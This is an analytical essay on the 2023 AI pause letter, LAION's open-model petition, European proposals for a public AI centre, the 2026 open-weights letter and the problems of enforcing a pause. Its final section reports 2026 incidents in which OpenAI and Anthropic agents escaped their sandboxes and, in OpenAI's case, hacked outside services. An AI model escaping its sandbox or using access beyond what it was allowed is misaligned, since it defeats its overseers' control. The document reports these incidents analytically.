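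Goertzel's safety argument was more about the values of future AI than about detecting faults. He expected machines with general human-level intelligence to learn values largely by working with people in education, medicine, science and the arts. He argued that if a few companies controlled that process, the machines would learn from a narrow part of humanity, while a well-designed open network could involve many more people. He conceded that decentralization is not good in itself and can spread chaos and destruction. He did not explain how a network without a controller would stop a member from running a harmful version.

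He was relaxed about this partly because he believed that large language models could never become generally intelligent, and that GPT-5 or GPT-6 would almost certainly still be unable to go far beyond their training data. He also thought a would-be poisoner's main difficulty was buying chemical agents, since information about them was easier to get. Much of his case against the pause relied on the first belief, which has become less plausible as language models have gained abilities he thought they would lack.

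### Signing the letter and asking for a public centre

Holger Hoos supported both a pause and public research. A computer scientist who had worked in Canada and the Netherlands, he became a Humboldt Professor for AI at RWTH Aachen University in 2022, according to Scholl's *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he explained that he signed the pause letter because he wanted to use the six months to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which regulations would reduce the risks. He said that more time for debate would have been better, but that holding back development for long was unrealistic. He thought the letter had already been useful because it had started a public debate.

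When the interviewer asked what should happen instead, Hoos said that Microsoft and Google had almost no competition in the field, and that he did not want a few profit-driven American corporations to control a key technology. He wanted the European Union to establish a large AI centre visible to the whole world. He said that fairly detailed plans existed and that the EU could carry them out for about €10 billion, similar to sums it had found during the pandemic. He did not break the figure down. At the time, €10 billion was worth nearly $11 billion, which would have covered the 100,000 chips that LAION asked for, with their servers and network, and left more than half for buildings, electricity and staff.

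He called the centre a "CERN for AI" and wanted it open to researchers everywhere. It would develop widely available language models that could compete with ChatGPT and GPT-4, so that small and medium-sized firms no longer had to buy the technology from American companies. It would also work on climate protection and product safety, for instance by using AI to check chips and software for errors. In the Humboldt Foundation interview, he answered those who thought Europe was too far behind by citing Airbus, which most experts had expected to fail against Boeing.

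The demands for a pause and an EU centre are compatible because they apply to different periods. An EU centre, like LAION's facility, would probably not have been running before a six-month pause ended, and a public model that only matched GPT-4 would have stayed within the letter's limit. The demands could conflict only if the pause became an indefinite ban, since a centre meant to compete with the leading companies would eventually have to exceed GPT-4. Hoos did not want an indefinite ban.

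Yoshua Bengio was one of two other signatories who combined the demands. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he regretted that competition was leading companies to abandon transparency and open science. He asked governments to invest in AI for priorities the private sector neglects, such as health research and fighting climate change. He thought people were far less likely to misuse such systems than a general one like GPT-4. His proposal was compatible with a much longer pause than Hoos's, because a program that searches for new battery materials does not have to rival the largest language models. But his proposal would not give small firms a public alternative to GPT-4.

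The Future of Life Institute lists Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, among the prominent signatories of its pause letter. He also signed an open letter by past and present presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which asked governments to give scientists enough resources for research on large models. The AAAI letter did not mention a pause, so it is not a reply to the call for one. Selman is nonetheless another signatory who saw no contradiction in supporting both a pause and more resources for research.

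In January 2024, Hoos described a more specific project in Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence*. Scientists from across the EU would leave their teaching and other research for a few years to build a public model together at one site. A new organisation would run the project, perhaps with scientists in charge instead of Commission officials. He put the cost at "small billions" of euros, including salaries and computers. His earlier figure of €10 billion was higher, but it covered a whole research centre rather than the development of a model.

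Hoos wanted this model to be open source so that others could alter it and build new applications. He also expected to train it on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset, which would avoid taking artists' and writers' work without permission. He cited the German translation company DeepL, which competed with Google Translate by using better data, as evidence that quality could make up for quantity.

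The Science|Business article raises two safety objections. Some people in the field oppose building another powerful system, whoever owns it. Others fear that users of an open model could remove its safeguards and that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons. Hoos answered that a public project would be safer because its developers would aim for transparency and trustworthiness and would not have to rush to please investors. He compared technology companies' restraints on their models to sticking plasters.

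Hoos's answer is relevant to the first objection, since careful developers may build a less dangerous system. It does little to address the second, because strangers who download the weights may not share the developers' good intentions. LAION at least proposed secured laboratories for the most dangerous work. Hoos could have added a rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release, but that rule would sometimes have required the centre to keep its best model closed.

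### The comparison with the human genome

Hoos's proposal for a centre predates the letter. It had been a core demand of CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, since 2018, according to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*. Six hundred researchers presented the network's programme that June, and more than 2,100 AI experts supported it within ninety days. On 26 June 2023, CLAIRE renewed the demand in a statement that Hoos prepared with Morten Irgens, another leading member, so the statement and Hoos's interviews are not independent sources of support.

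CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* is more critical of European policy than of American companies. It argues that the EU's investment strategy had mostly failed because officials had spread modest sums over many projects and hoped coordination would add up to something large. Training leading generative models required a single, AI-specific computing infrastructure, which Europe did not have in either the public or private sector. CLAIRE asked for a large one, publicly owned and operated, along with grants for individual scientists, long-term funding for research networks and stronger leadership within the Commission. It also hoped the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway would take part.

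The statement compares the situation to the race to sequence human DNA in the 1990s. A company, Celera Genomics, had shown that it could do the work for profit. According to CLAIRE, governments then decided that the knowledge was too important to leave to industry and launched a huge public effort, led by the United States, that made the genome available to both non-profit researchers and companies.

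CLAIRE has the order of events wrong. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and Celera, its commercial rival, was founded in 1998. By then the public scientists already had years of experience, funding and laboratories, and they accelerated their work to keep up. A European AI centre would have started behind companies that already had the machines, the staff and the leading models.

The comparison still supports part of CLAIRE's case, because it shows that governments can keep important knowledge public while a company is trying to profit from it, and that industry can benefit when they do. But the sequencers had a fixed target. Once they had read most of the human genome, others could use the result for decades. A leading language model becomes outdated within a year or two, so the public centre would have to train another. Publishing a DNA sequence also carries different risks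 from publishing a model that can write software or give instructions. The genome project is a better argument for paying for public AI research than for releasing every result.

CLAIRE gave a safety reason for its plan, which was that companies and public bodies were increasingly using generative systems whose weaknesses were poorly understood and which did not meet the EU's own requirements for trustworthy AI. However, the statement never mentions the pause letter. It belongs to a campaign that was already five years old, which Hoos and Irgens have continued. In *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), published by CESAER, an association of technical universities, they called for a centre founded by treaty. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they accused the Commission of borrowing their terms and diluting them.

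Other groups had similar aims but were not responding to the letter. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2023) had started its LEAM initiative for large European models in 2021, after GPT-3 made it worry about dependence on American technology. Stella Biderman, who headed the American non-profit EleutherAI, asked the US government to fund more open research. She argued in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that keeping models closed only hides their dangers, but did not discuss a pause.

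### The positions compared

The table includes LAION for comparison, and CLAIRE because Hoos helped write its statement. "None stated" means the person or organisation did not ask for public money in the reply, though they may well have welcomed it.

| | Position on the pause | Openness sought | Public money sought | Safety reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Against | Open-source models, with training data for researchers | An international facility with 100,000 accelerators | Outsiders find faults sooner, and secured laboratories contain dangerous work |
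| Krause and Ilic, ETH Zurich | Against | Openly trained language models and open datasets | None stated | Researchers can trace flaws to the data and correct them in training |
| TNO | Shared the alarm but doubted the pause | Transparent, accountable systems, with no call for open weights | Rapid investment in safety research | Nobody understands how large models get their abilities |
| Luccioni, Hugging Face | Called it vague and ineffective | Disclosure of training data and capabilities | None stated | Disclosure and limits on use address existing harms |
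| LeCun and Ng | Against | Open research and more transparency | Basic research, suggested by Ng | More knowledge makes AI safer, and regulators can stop harmful products |
| Goertzel | Against | Open, decentralized systems | None stated | AI learns better values if many people take part |
| Hoos | Signed the letter | A centre open to the world and, from 2024, an open-source model | About €10 billion for the centre | Public developers need not rush or satisfy investors |
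| CLAIRE | Not mentioned | Leading research and technology available to the public | A large public centre, research networks and grants | People rely on systems whose weaknesses nobody understands well |
| Bengio | Signed the letter | Transparency and open science | AI for health, climate and other neglected priorities | Specialized systems are harder to misuse than general ones |

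## Who backed the proposals and who objected

LAION's petition collected 3,627 signatures on openPetition. When it had just over 2,000, The Decoder reported that most signatories came from the United States and Germany. Several well-known researchers supported it, some of whom worked with LAION or for companies that had paid for its work. On the petition's page, objectors warned of catastrophe, accused LAION of theft and, in one case, asked for the proposed facility to be used differently.

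### Nine prominent supporters

In April 2023 Hahn named nine prominent supporters but did not quote their reasons. Five were academics, two worked for technology companies, and two had ties to Stability AI, whose image generator had been trained on LAION's data.

| Supporter | Position in spring 2023 | Known tie to LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Surya Ganguli | Theoretical physicist at Stanford University | None |
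| Konrad Kording | Researcher at the University of Pennsylvania | None |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA | None |
| Irina Rish | Professor of machine learning in Montreal | Applied with Jenia Jitsev for time on public supercomputers |
| Kristian Kersting | Professor in Darmstadt and co-director of the research centre hessian.AI | A colleague co-wrote the LAION-5B paper |
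| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face | His company gave LAION money |
| Joscha Bach | Cognitive scientist and AI researcher at Intel | None |
| David Ha | Head of strategy at Stability AI | His company gave LAION money and computing |
| Robin Rombach | Main author of Stable Diffusion and doctoral student in Munich | Trained the model on LAION's data |

The academics had an interest in the proposal, since they could have applied for time on the new machine. But some also knew from their work how scarce such time was. Rish, for example, led a project on the American supercomputer Summit to build large open-source models, according to LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). The academics' support is therefore good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that 100,000 chips were the right solution.

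Schmidhuber gave his view of the pause separately in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, a column for the Swiss broadcaster's website swissinfo. He expected many researchers, companies and governments to ignore the letter, because each great power would reason that if it stopped, another would carry on, perhaps secretly, and gain an advantage. He also said a moratorium would hurt Switzerland's competitiveness. He was chief scientist of NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano that aimed to build the first practical general-purpose AI. His column supports LAION's claim that a pause would fail, but does not argue for open models or a public facility.

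None of the nine endorsers was known mainly for work on computer security or on containing dangerous organisms. LAION's plan for secured laboratories depended on both kinds of expertise, so their endorsements add little to the case for the laboratories.

### Stability AI's money and its chief executive's signature

Emad Mostaque's first gift to LAION was about $9,000 or $10,000 worth of cloud computing. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, that would have bought at most 10,000 hours, a thirtieth of what Mehdi Cherti considered normal for a comparatively small training run. LAION relied on publicly funded computing for its largest experiments. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues report training their CLIP models on between 128 and 400 chips at a time, and thank the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing for time on Jülich's supercomputer.

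Support continued after the gift. In the same acknowledgments, LAION's members thank Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support" and for hosting data and models, but they give no amounts. Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher's Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023), which Gulf News carried, describes Hugging Face's contribution as a one-off donation, but the acknowledgment is better evidence because it comes from LAION itself.

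Stability AI benefited in return. It hired two of LAION's researchers and, by April 2023, was seeking a $4 billion valuation, which Bloomberg attributed largely to LAION's data. Christoph Schuhmann told Bloomberg that he had made no money from LAION and had turned down job offers to keep it independent. The news site Semafor reported that Mostaque had also approached the academics developing what became Stable Diffusion and offered to fund their models and doctoral research. Rombach was one of them.

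Stability AI's chief executive, Mostaque, signed the pause letter, as Fortune reported on the day LAION launched its petition against it. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Stability AI's head of strategy supported LAION's petition, but given Mostaque's position, LAION was presumably not just speaking for its sponsor.

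Both positions could have benefited Stability AI. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI without affecting Stability AI's products. A public facility would have given the company free models to build on, and Semafor noted that it had no rich partner to absorb the cost of training. This does not prove that either Mostaque or Ha chose his position for that reason, and they may simply have disagreed.

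Such ties are a reason to give less weight to supporters' claims that nobody can check, such as whether governments could run the facility well. They matter less to the claim that outsiders find faults sooner when they can study a model and its data, because researchers can test that on actual models regardless of who paid LAION.

### Objections on the petition's page

Visitors to openPetition can post arguments for and against a petition. They supply their own names and sources, and nothing on the page confirms who wrote a comment. One supporter cited "discord server" as a source. The comments show which objections people raised in 2023, but they are not a survey of opinion.

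The highest-rated objection was that further advances in AI risked an existential catastrophe. Another objector asked whether everybody should have an AI at home that could help to engineer something lethal. The comment cites a *Nature* article from the previous year, probably the report on a drug-discovery program that had proposed thousands of toxic molecules. The first objection would apply to LAION's facility even if it never published a model, because its chips would still speed up research. Keeping dangerous models in secured laboratories would partly address the second, which is about release.

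Several objectors attacked LAION's record. They accused it of taking copyrighted pictures and personal data without consent, and one wrote, "We know you are deeply entangled with Stability AI." Another objected that LAION had collected data under legal permissions meant for research and then passed it to companies. European copyright law gives research organisations wider permission than companies to copy works for data mining, so there is a real question about companies using data that a non-profit gathered. One comment alleged that LAION's collection included images of child abuse. Schuhmann told Bloomberg he was unaware of any child nudity in it and would remove such links if someone reported them. Outsiders later found links to illegal images in it.

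Analytics India Magazine's *‘Pause of Giant AI Experiments’ is A Misguided Approach* reported similar complaints on Twitter, where some users suspected the petition was a marketing gimmick. The magazine also objected to open release. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion openly, and developers had found ways to make it produce images the company said it did not allow.

LAION's petition did not explain what data the facility would train its models on, and one commenter asked about this. According to Bloomberg, Schuhmann's view was that anything on the open web was fair game, but a public institution could hardly have taken that position. Governments would have had to license the web material, rely on a research exemption or train on less of it.

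Openness also made these complaints possible. Anyone can search LAION's collection, so Getty Images could allege in its lawsuit against Stability AI that LAION had scraped 12 million of its pictures. Schuhmann pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what had gone into DALL-E 2. That is a fair argument for requiring companies to disclose their data, but LAION still did not have the consent of the people whose pictures it listed.

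A comment signed "Thomas Dietterich, Oregon, USA" raises a different objection. The name and place match those of a prominent machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, though anyone could have typed them. The commenter agreed that the world needed such a computing facility but said the petition oversold large language models. The commenter argued that the models' lack of truthfulness made them unfit for most uses and that research needed more diverse approaches.

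The remark about usefulness looks wrong now. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own language model. The point about diversity still holds, because it concerns how to divide the machine's time. If a single training run can fill all 100,000 chips for weeks, a board that wants the most capable open model will keep turning away people with other ideas. LAION proposed no rule for sharing time between such a run and other projects.

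### Open Future's endorsement

Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared digital resources, endorsed the petition on 13 April 2023. Writing for Open Future, Alek Tarkowski approved of the petition because it would democratize AI by having elected institutions oversee the development of the models and by letting the public use the results. The think tank had already been asking European governments to pay for digital infrastructure built on open-source software, and Tarkowski saw LAION's facility as the same idea applied to AI.

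Tarkowski also thought LAION's petition answered a common argument against open models. OpenAI had moved away from open source, ostensibly over security and responsible use. He argued that under LAION's plan, democratic institutions would ensure responsible use without the secrecy.

Democratic oversight works only until a model is released. An elected body can decide what the facility trains, which tests a model must pass and whether to publish it. Oversight makes the decision to publish more legitimate, but it doesn't make publication any easier to reverse.

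### From a facility to a principle

LAION repeated its request for public computing on 28 April 2023, in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. LAION asked the EU to build large supercomputing facilities for AI research, under public oversight, and to test the highest-risk systems there in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict security controls. This request was now the last of three recommendations, after two about protecting open-source developers from the draft AI Act. Schmidhuber, Rish, Kersting and Rombach supported the letter, as did Holger Hoos, who had signed the pause letter a month earlier. LAION had also gained institutional support from ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, and from the KI Bundesverband.

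LAION wrote to the Parliament again in September. In its summary of that letter, LAION asks legislators to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology and to reward open release. The summary does not mention a public facility. Ha signed as head of a new company, Sakana AI, and Yann LeCun joined the supporters.

The coalition became far broader in October 2023, when Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* drew 1,821 signatures. Jitsev and Rish signed it, as did Huu Nguyen, another of the petition's writers. Other signatories included LeCun, Andrew Ng, France's digital minister, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

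Abeba Birhane had studied LAION's data, and she told Bloomberg that people in the field had "a sense of entitlement" to whatever they could collect from the web. Yet she signed the same statement as two of the petition's four writers. A critic of how LAION gathered its data could still believe that outsiders should be able to inspect such data.

The signatories could agree partly because they left many questions open. They acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. They wanted investment in approaches ranging from open source to open science, but they did not say who should pay, and they did not ask for a supercomputer or a new public institution. Mozilla's list is therefore evidence of wide support for outside scrutiny, but not of support for LAION's facility.

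### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026, the largest technology companies took up the argument about scrutiny. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter urging policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Willison counted 235 companies behind it on 2 August, and Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270. The campaign was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the leading American systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some American officials were reportedly considering banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models.

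*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), from Microsoft and other companies, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. It adds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

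The companies' argument resembles LAION's, but their remedy differs. They want policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, which a government could do by building a public machine or by paying for time on commercial ones. They do not ask for a public facility, and several of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, rent out computing and would profit from the commercial route. When they write about control, they mean a customer's control over its own data and its own copy of a model, not public control.

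| | Public computing | Public control | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's petition, March 2023 | An international facility with 100,000 accelerators | Oversight by democratically elected institutions | Open to researchers |
| LAION's letter, April 2023 | Large EU facilities | Public oversight of those facilities | Part of what LAION means by an open-source release |
| Mozilla's statement, October 2023 | No request | Better tools for regulators | No specific request |
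| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Wider access for startups and researchers | No request | Investment in shared datasets, with no duty on developers to publish their own |

The companies also claim the benefits of scrutiny, but they are less open than LAION wanted, because researchers cannot tell from the weights alone what data a model was trained on.

The list of signatories that Microsoft published in August includes Hugging Face, Mozilla and Sakana AI, but not LAION. It also includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that LAION had accused by name in 2023 of holding too much power over AI. OpenAI was a late addition. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. When journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a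 possible ban, he replied that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

Many of these companies profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and the cloud companies rent out those chips. Their support shows that open weights had come to appeal to businesses, well beyond the volunteer groups of 2023. It is little evidence about safety, because a chip maker gains from a popular open model whether or not anybody examines it for faults.

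### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's behalf on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

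He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He feared that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond even in the best case. Schuhmann's comparison with computer viruses left out this kind of harm.

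Amodei answered a slightly stronger claim than the companies had made. They wrote that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, and never used the word "necessarily". But they did present defence as a reason not to prohibit open weights, without distinguishing fields where defenders can respond quickly from fields where they cannot. His biological example is a serious objection to that omission.

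He did not think a ban on American companies using Chinese models would help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and startups.

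The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those on it, according to The Next Web. Lee had a commercial interest as well. According to the same article, Amodei had argued for years before this dispute that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

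The proposal for tests is closer to LAION's original plan than anything in the companies' letter is, because LAION also wanted experts to study dangerous systems under public rules. Amodei did not specify who would run the tests or what result would block a release. Those details matter more for open models because nobody can recall an open model if a test misses a danger.

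## Whether a pause would drive development out of sight

LAION argued that a pause would make it harder for outsiders to examine the most advanced systems. In its view, nobody could enforce a pause on every company and state that might train a large model, so public researchers, who generally follow rules, would stop while companies and governments carried on covertly. Schuhmann and colleagues made this argument in one sentence of the petition and offered no evidence for it. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich argued much the same.

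### Public researchers had little to stop

The letter's scope weakens the part of the argument about public researchers. The letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, which no public laboratory could then train, so LAION could have complied fully and still collected data, trained CLIP models and tested other people's systems.

LAION could reply that it did not want public researchers to stay at that level. It asked for models like GPT-4 and for a facility that could have trained far larger ones. If governments had kept the limit for years, the facility would have had to obey it while a cheating company went ahead. This is a fair objection to a long pause but a weak one to a six-month pause, because the facility would not have been running within six months.

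If companies had respected the limit, it might even have helped LAION. The letter's proposal would have let anyone match GPT-4, so public laboratories could have gained on the leaders while the leaders paused. The Future of Life Institute played down this effect in its FAQs, telling people worried about rival countries that six months was too short for others to catch up.

That assurance would be harder to give in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the closed companies paused for six months, open-weight developers might catch up. They might also slow down, since some of them train on the outputs of stronger models, which would no longer be improving. LAION would presumably have welcomed a smaller gap, but people who fear the release of powerful weights would not.

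### How a government could notice a secret training run

On enforcement, the Future of Life Institute first pointed out that only a small number of companies were involved. In its FAQs, it supposed that these companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. In April 2023, its paper *Policymaking in the Pause* added proposals for governments. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next-largest model, which supports the claim that very few developers were near the limit.

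The institute argued that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because governments can measure it and only a few firms make the necessary chips. Under its proposal, a laboratory would have to complete a risk assessment before getting a large amount of computing power. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would check who their customers were. Governments would monitor the use of data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to a large unauthorized run. Independent auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before deployment.

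The audits would do the least against covert work, since a company hiding a model would not submit it for certification. Much therefore depends on monitoring the chips. To catch a covert run the size of GPT-4's, governments would have to detect the use of about 6,800 H100s for three months, based on the earlier formula for training time and 40 per cent utilisation. That is a little over 1 per cent of the H100s TSMC was expected to deliver in 2023.

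A large cloud company could own that many chips for ordinary reasons. A register of chip sales would show a regulator where the chips were, but not whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The institute's proposals for data centres and chip software were meant to provide that information, but neither system was in place. The paper also acknowledges that companies in countries subject to American export controls had got round the controls by renting chips from cloud providers, so it calls for cloud companies to check their customers too.

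Two years after the letter, tools for verifying and enforcing a pause were still mostly proposals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists properties that inspectors could check immediately or in the near future, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published the same month, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to chips. They described the computing infrastructure behind large training runs as largely unregulated.

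LAION was therefore right that governments could not have enforced a pause in spring 2023, at least not within six months, but that does not mean companies would have cheated. A company that trained a forbidden model could not sell it without revealing what it had done, so its main reward would have been a head start when the pause ended. Its employees would also have had to keep the secret. This argument applies less well to states, because an army or intelligence service can use a model without telling anybody.

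Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate about pauses held that September, describes how advocates of a longer, government-run pause hoped to deal with unwilling states. They would ban exports of advanced chips to those states and apply the kind of diplomatic pressure used against the spread of nuclear weapons. Such a ban gives countries outside the agreement a reason to make their own chips, and it doesn't stop a member from breaking the agreement at home.

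### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at the non-profit EleutherAI, made the debate's fullest argument that a pause would backfire. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she shared LAION's worry that one would drive work out of sight, but put more weight on the pause's effect on safety research.

Belrose assumed that only some countries would pause, because each government would have strong economic and military reasons to refuse or cheat. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could then rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to employers in other countries, or work for them remotely. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as training a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently. Belrose went into more detail than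 LAION, and described how a pause could change who does the work as well as how visible it is.

She also argued that, even if nobody cheated, a pause would hinder alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers need to try a method on a model, see where it fails and correct it. If they could use only models no stronger than GPT-4, they would not see the faults that appear in stronger ones. As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people who were worried about general AI had no such system to study. In her view, they produced mostly theory, much of it misleading.

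Commenters disputed this history. One replied that very few people had worked on alignment in those years, and that later experimenters had built on their concepts. Others said that GPT-4 gave researchers more than enough to study. One estimated that it alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Belrose answered that she expected research to become much worse, but not to return to pure theory.

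But most of those theses would have needed OpenAI's cooperation, because it had not released GPT-4's weights. The same problem affects Belrose's argument that neural networks are "white boxes". She meant that developers can read and change every weight, and can calculate which small change to each one would improve the model's behaviour. Several commenters objected that being able to read billions of unlabelled numbers is very different from understanding them. Even by her definition, GPT-4 was a white box only to OpenAI. For everyone else, access to the weights of existing models mattered at least as much as whether a bigger model was coming. Belrose leaned towards publishing weights, with some reservations about misuse.

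Another reply was that a pause would hold back AI's abilities along with the research on controlling them, so safety researchers would not fall further behind, and that governments could use the time to write rules. Belrose answered that a pause risked a sudden jump when it ended, because chips would have kept improving and developers could use all the improvement at once. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

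For the six months in the letter, the same formula gives a factor of only 1.15. Better hardware alone would not produce much of a jump, though developers could also save up money and ideas. Belrose's argument is much stronger against the indefinite pause some of her commenters wanted than against the one the Future of Life Institute asked for. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim complained that people could not sensibly agree or disagree with a moratorium until somebody stated its details.

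The commenter who gave the most detail thought many of her objections applied to a low limit but not to a high one. The commenter supposed, for example, that a training run of 10³⁰ operations would produce dangerously powerful AI in 2030. In that case, the commenter argued, a limit of 10²³ operations would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake, while a limit of 10²⁸ would delay the dangerous system without causing most of these problems.

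The numbers are invented, but the reasoning about size is sound. On the assumptions used above for GPT-4, a run of 10²⁸ operations would occupy more than three million H100s for three months. That is over twice the computing power of the largest site known in November 2026, and nobody could pass it off as a normal cloud business. The pause letter's limit of around 2 × 10²⁵ operations was roughly midway between the two examples on a logarithmic scale.

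Another commenter said developers could get round even the high limit by training several dozen models just below it and joining them into one system. Someone replied by suggesting a cap on how many such runs anyone could do, along with audits of their accounts. The exchange then returned to the problem of states. Sceptics expected that the United States and China would never inspect their own secret laboratories. Supporters pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited nuclear sites even during the Cold War. AI inspectors would have a harder job in one respect, because a computer can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any physical change.

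### Companies disclosed less without a pause

No general pause followed the letter, so LAION's prediction is untested, but we can check whether companies became more secretive anyway. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues began scoring companies' transparency in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives a company a point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough information, covering topics such as its training data, the computing power it used and its tests for dangerous abilities.

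| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 partly reflects a change of method. For the first edition, the team gathered information that companies had already made public. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), it asked companies to submit reports, and 14 of the 19 it contacted did so. On average, these companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators each. This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can get companies to disclose more just by asking them and publishing the scores.

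*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the improvement had not lasted. Since 2024, scores had fallen by between 2 and 6 points for Amazon, Anthropic and Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Among the six companies included in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, which OpenAI had also withheld for GPT-4.

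The averages exaggerate the fall. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025, added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, so competition does not force every company to be secretive.

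LAION was right to worry about secrecy, but companies became more secretive without a pause. A pause might still have made secrecy worse. The index can't be used to test this because it scores companies on their flagship models, so a model that a company trained and never mentioned would not affect its score. For many of the subjects on which companies disclosed least, Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure, and they suggested that governments consider intervening. Governments could require such disclosure with or without a pause.

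### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. Its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety rules.

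On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

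OpenAI's security improvements after the July attack proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. An agent assigned to look up information had found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (Beijing Business Today, 2026).

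OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models, and any internal use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI later said the pause had lasted until 1 October. In October the company also decided to end its frontier models' internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

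Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its own models had got out of their test environments. Beijing Business Today reports that the company then suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

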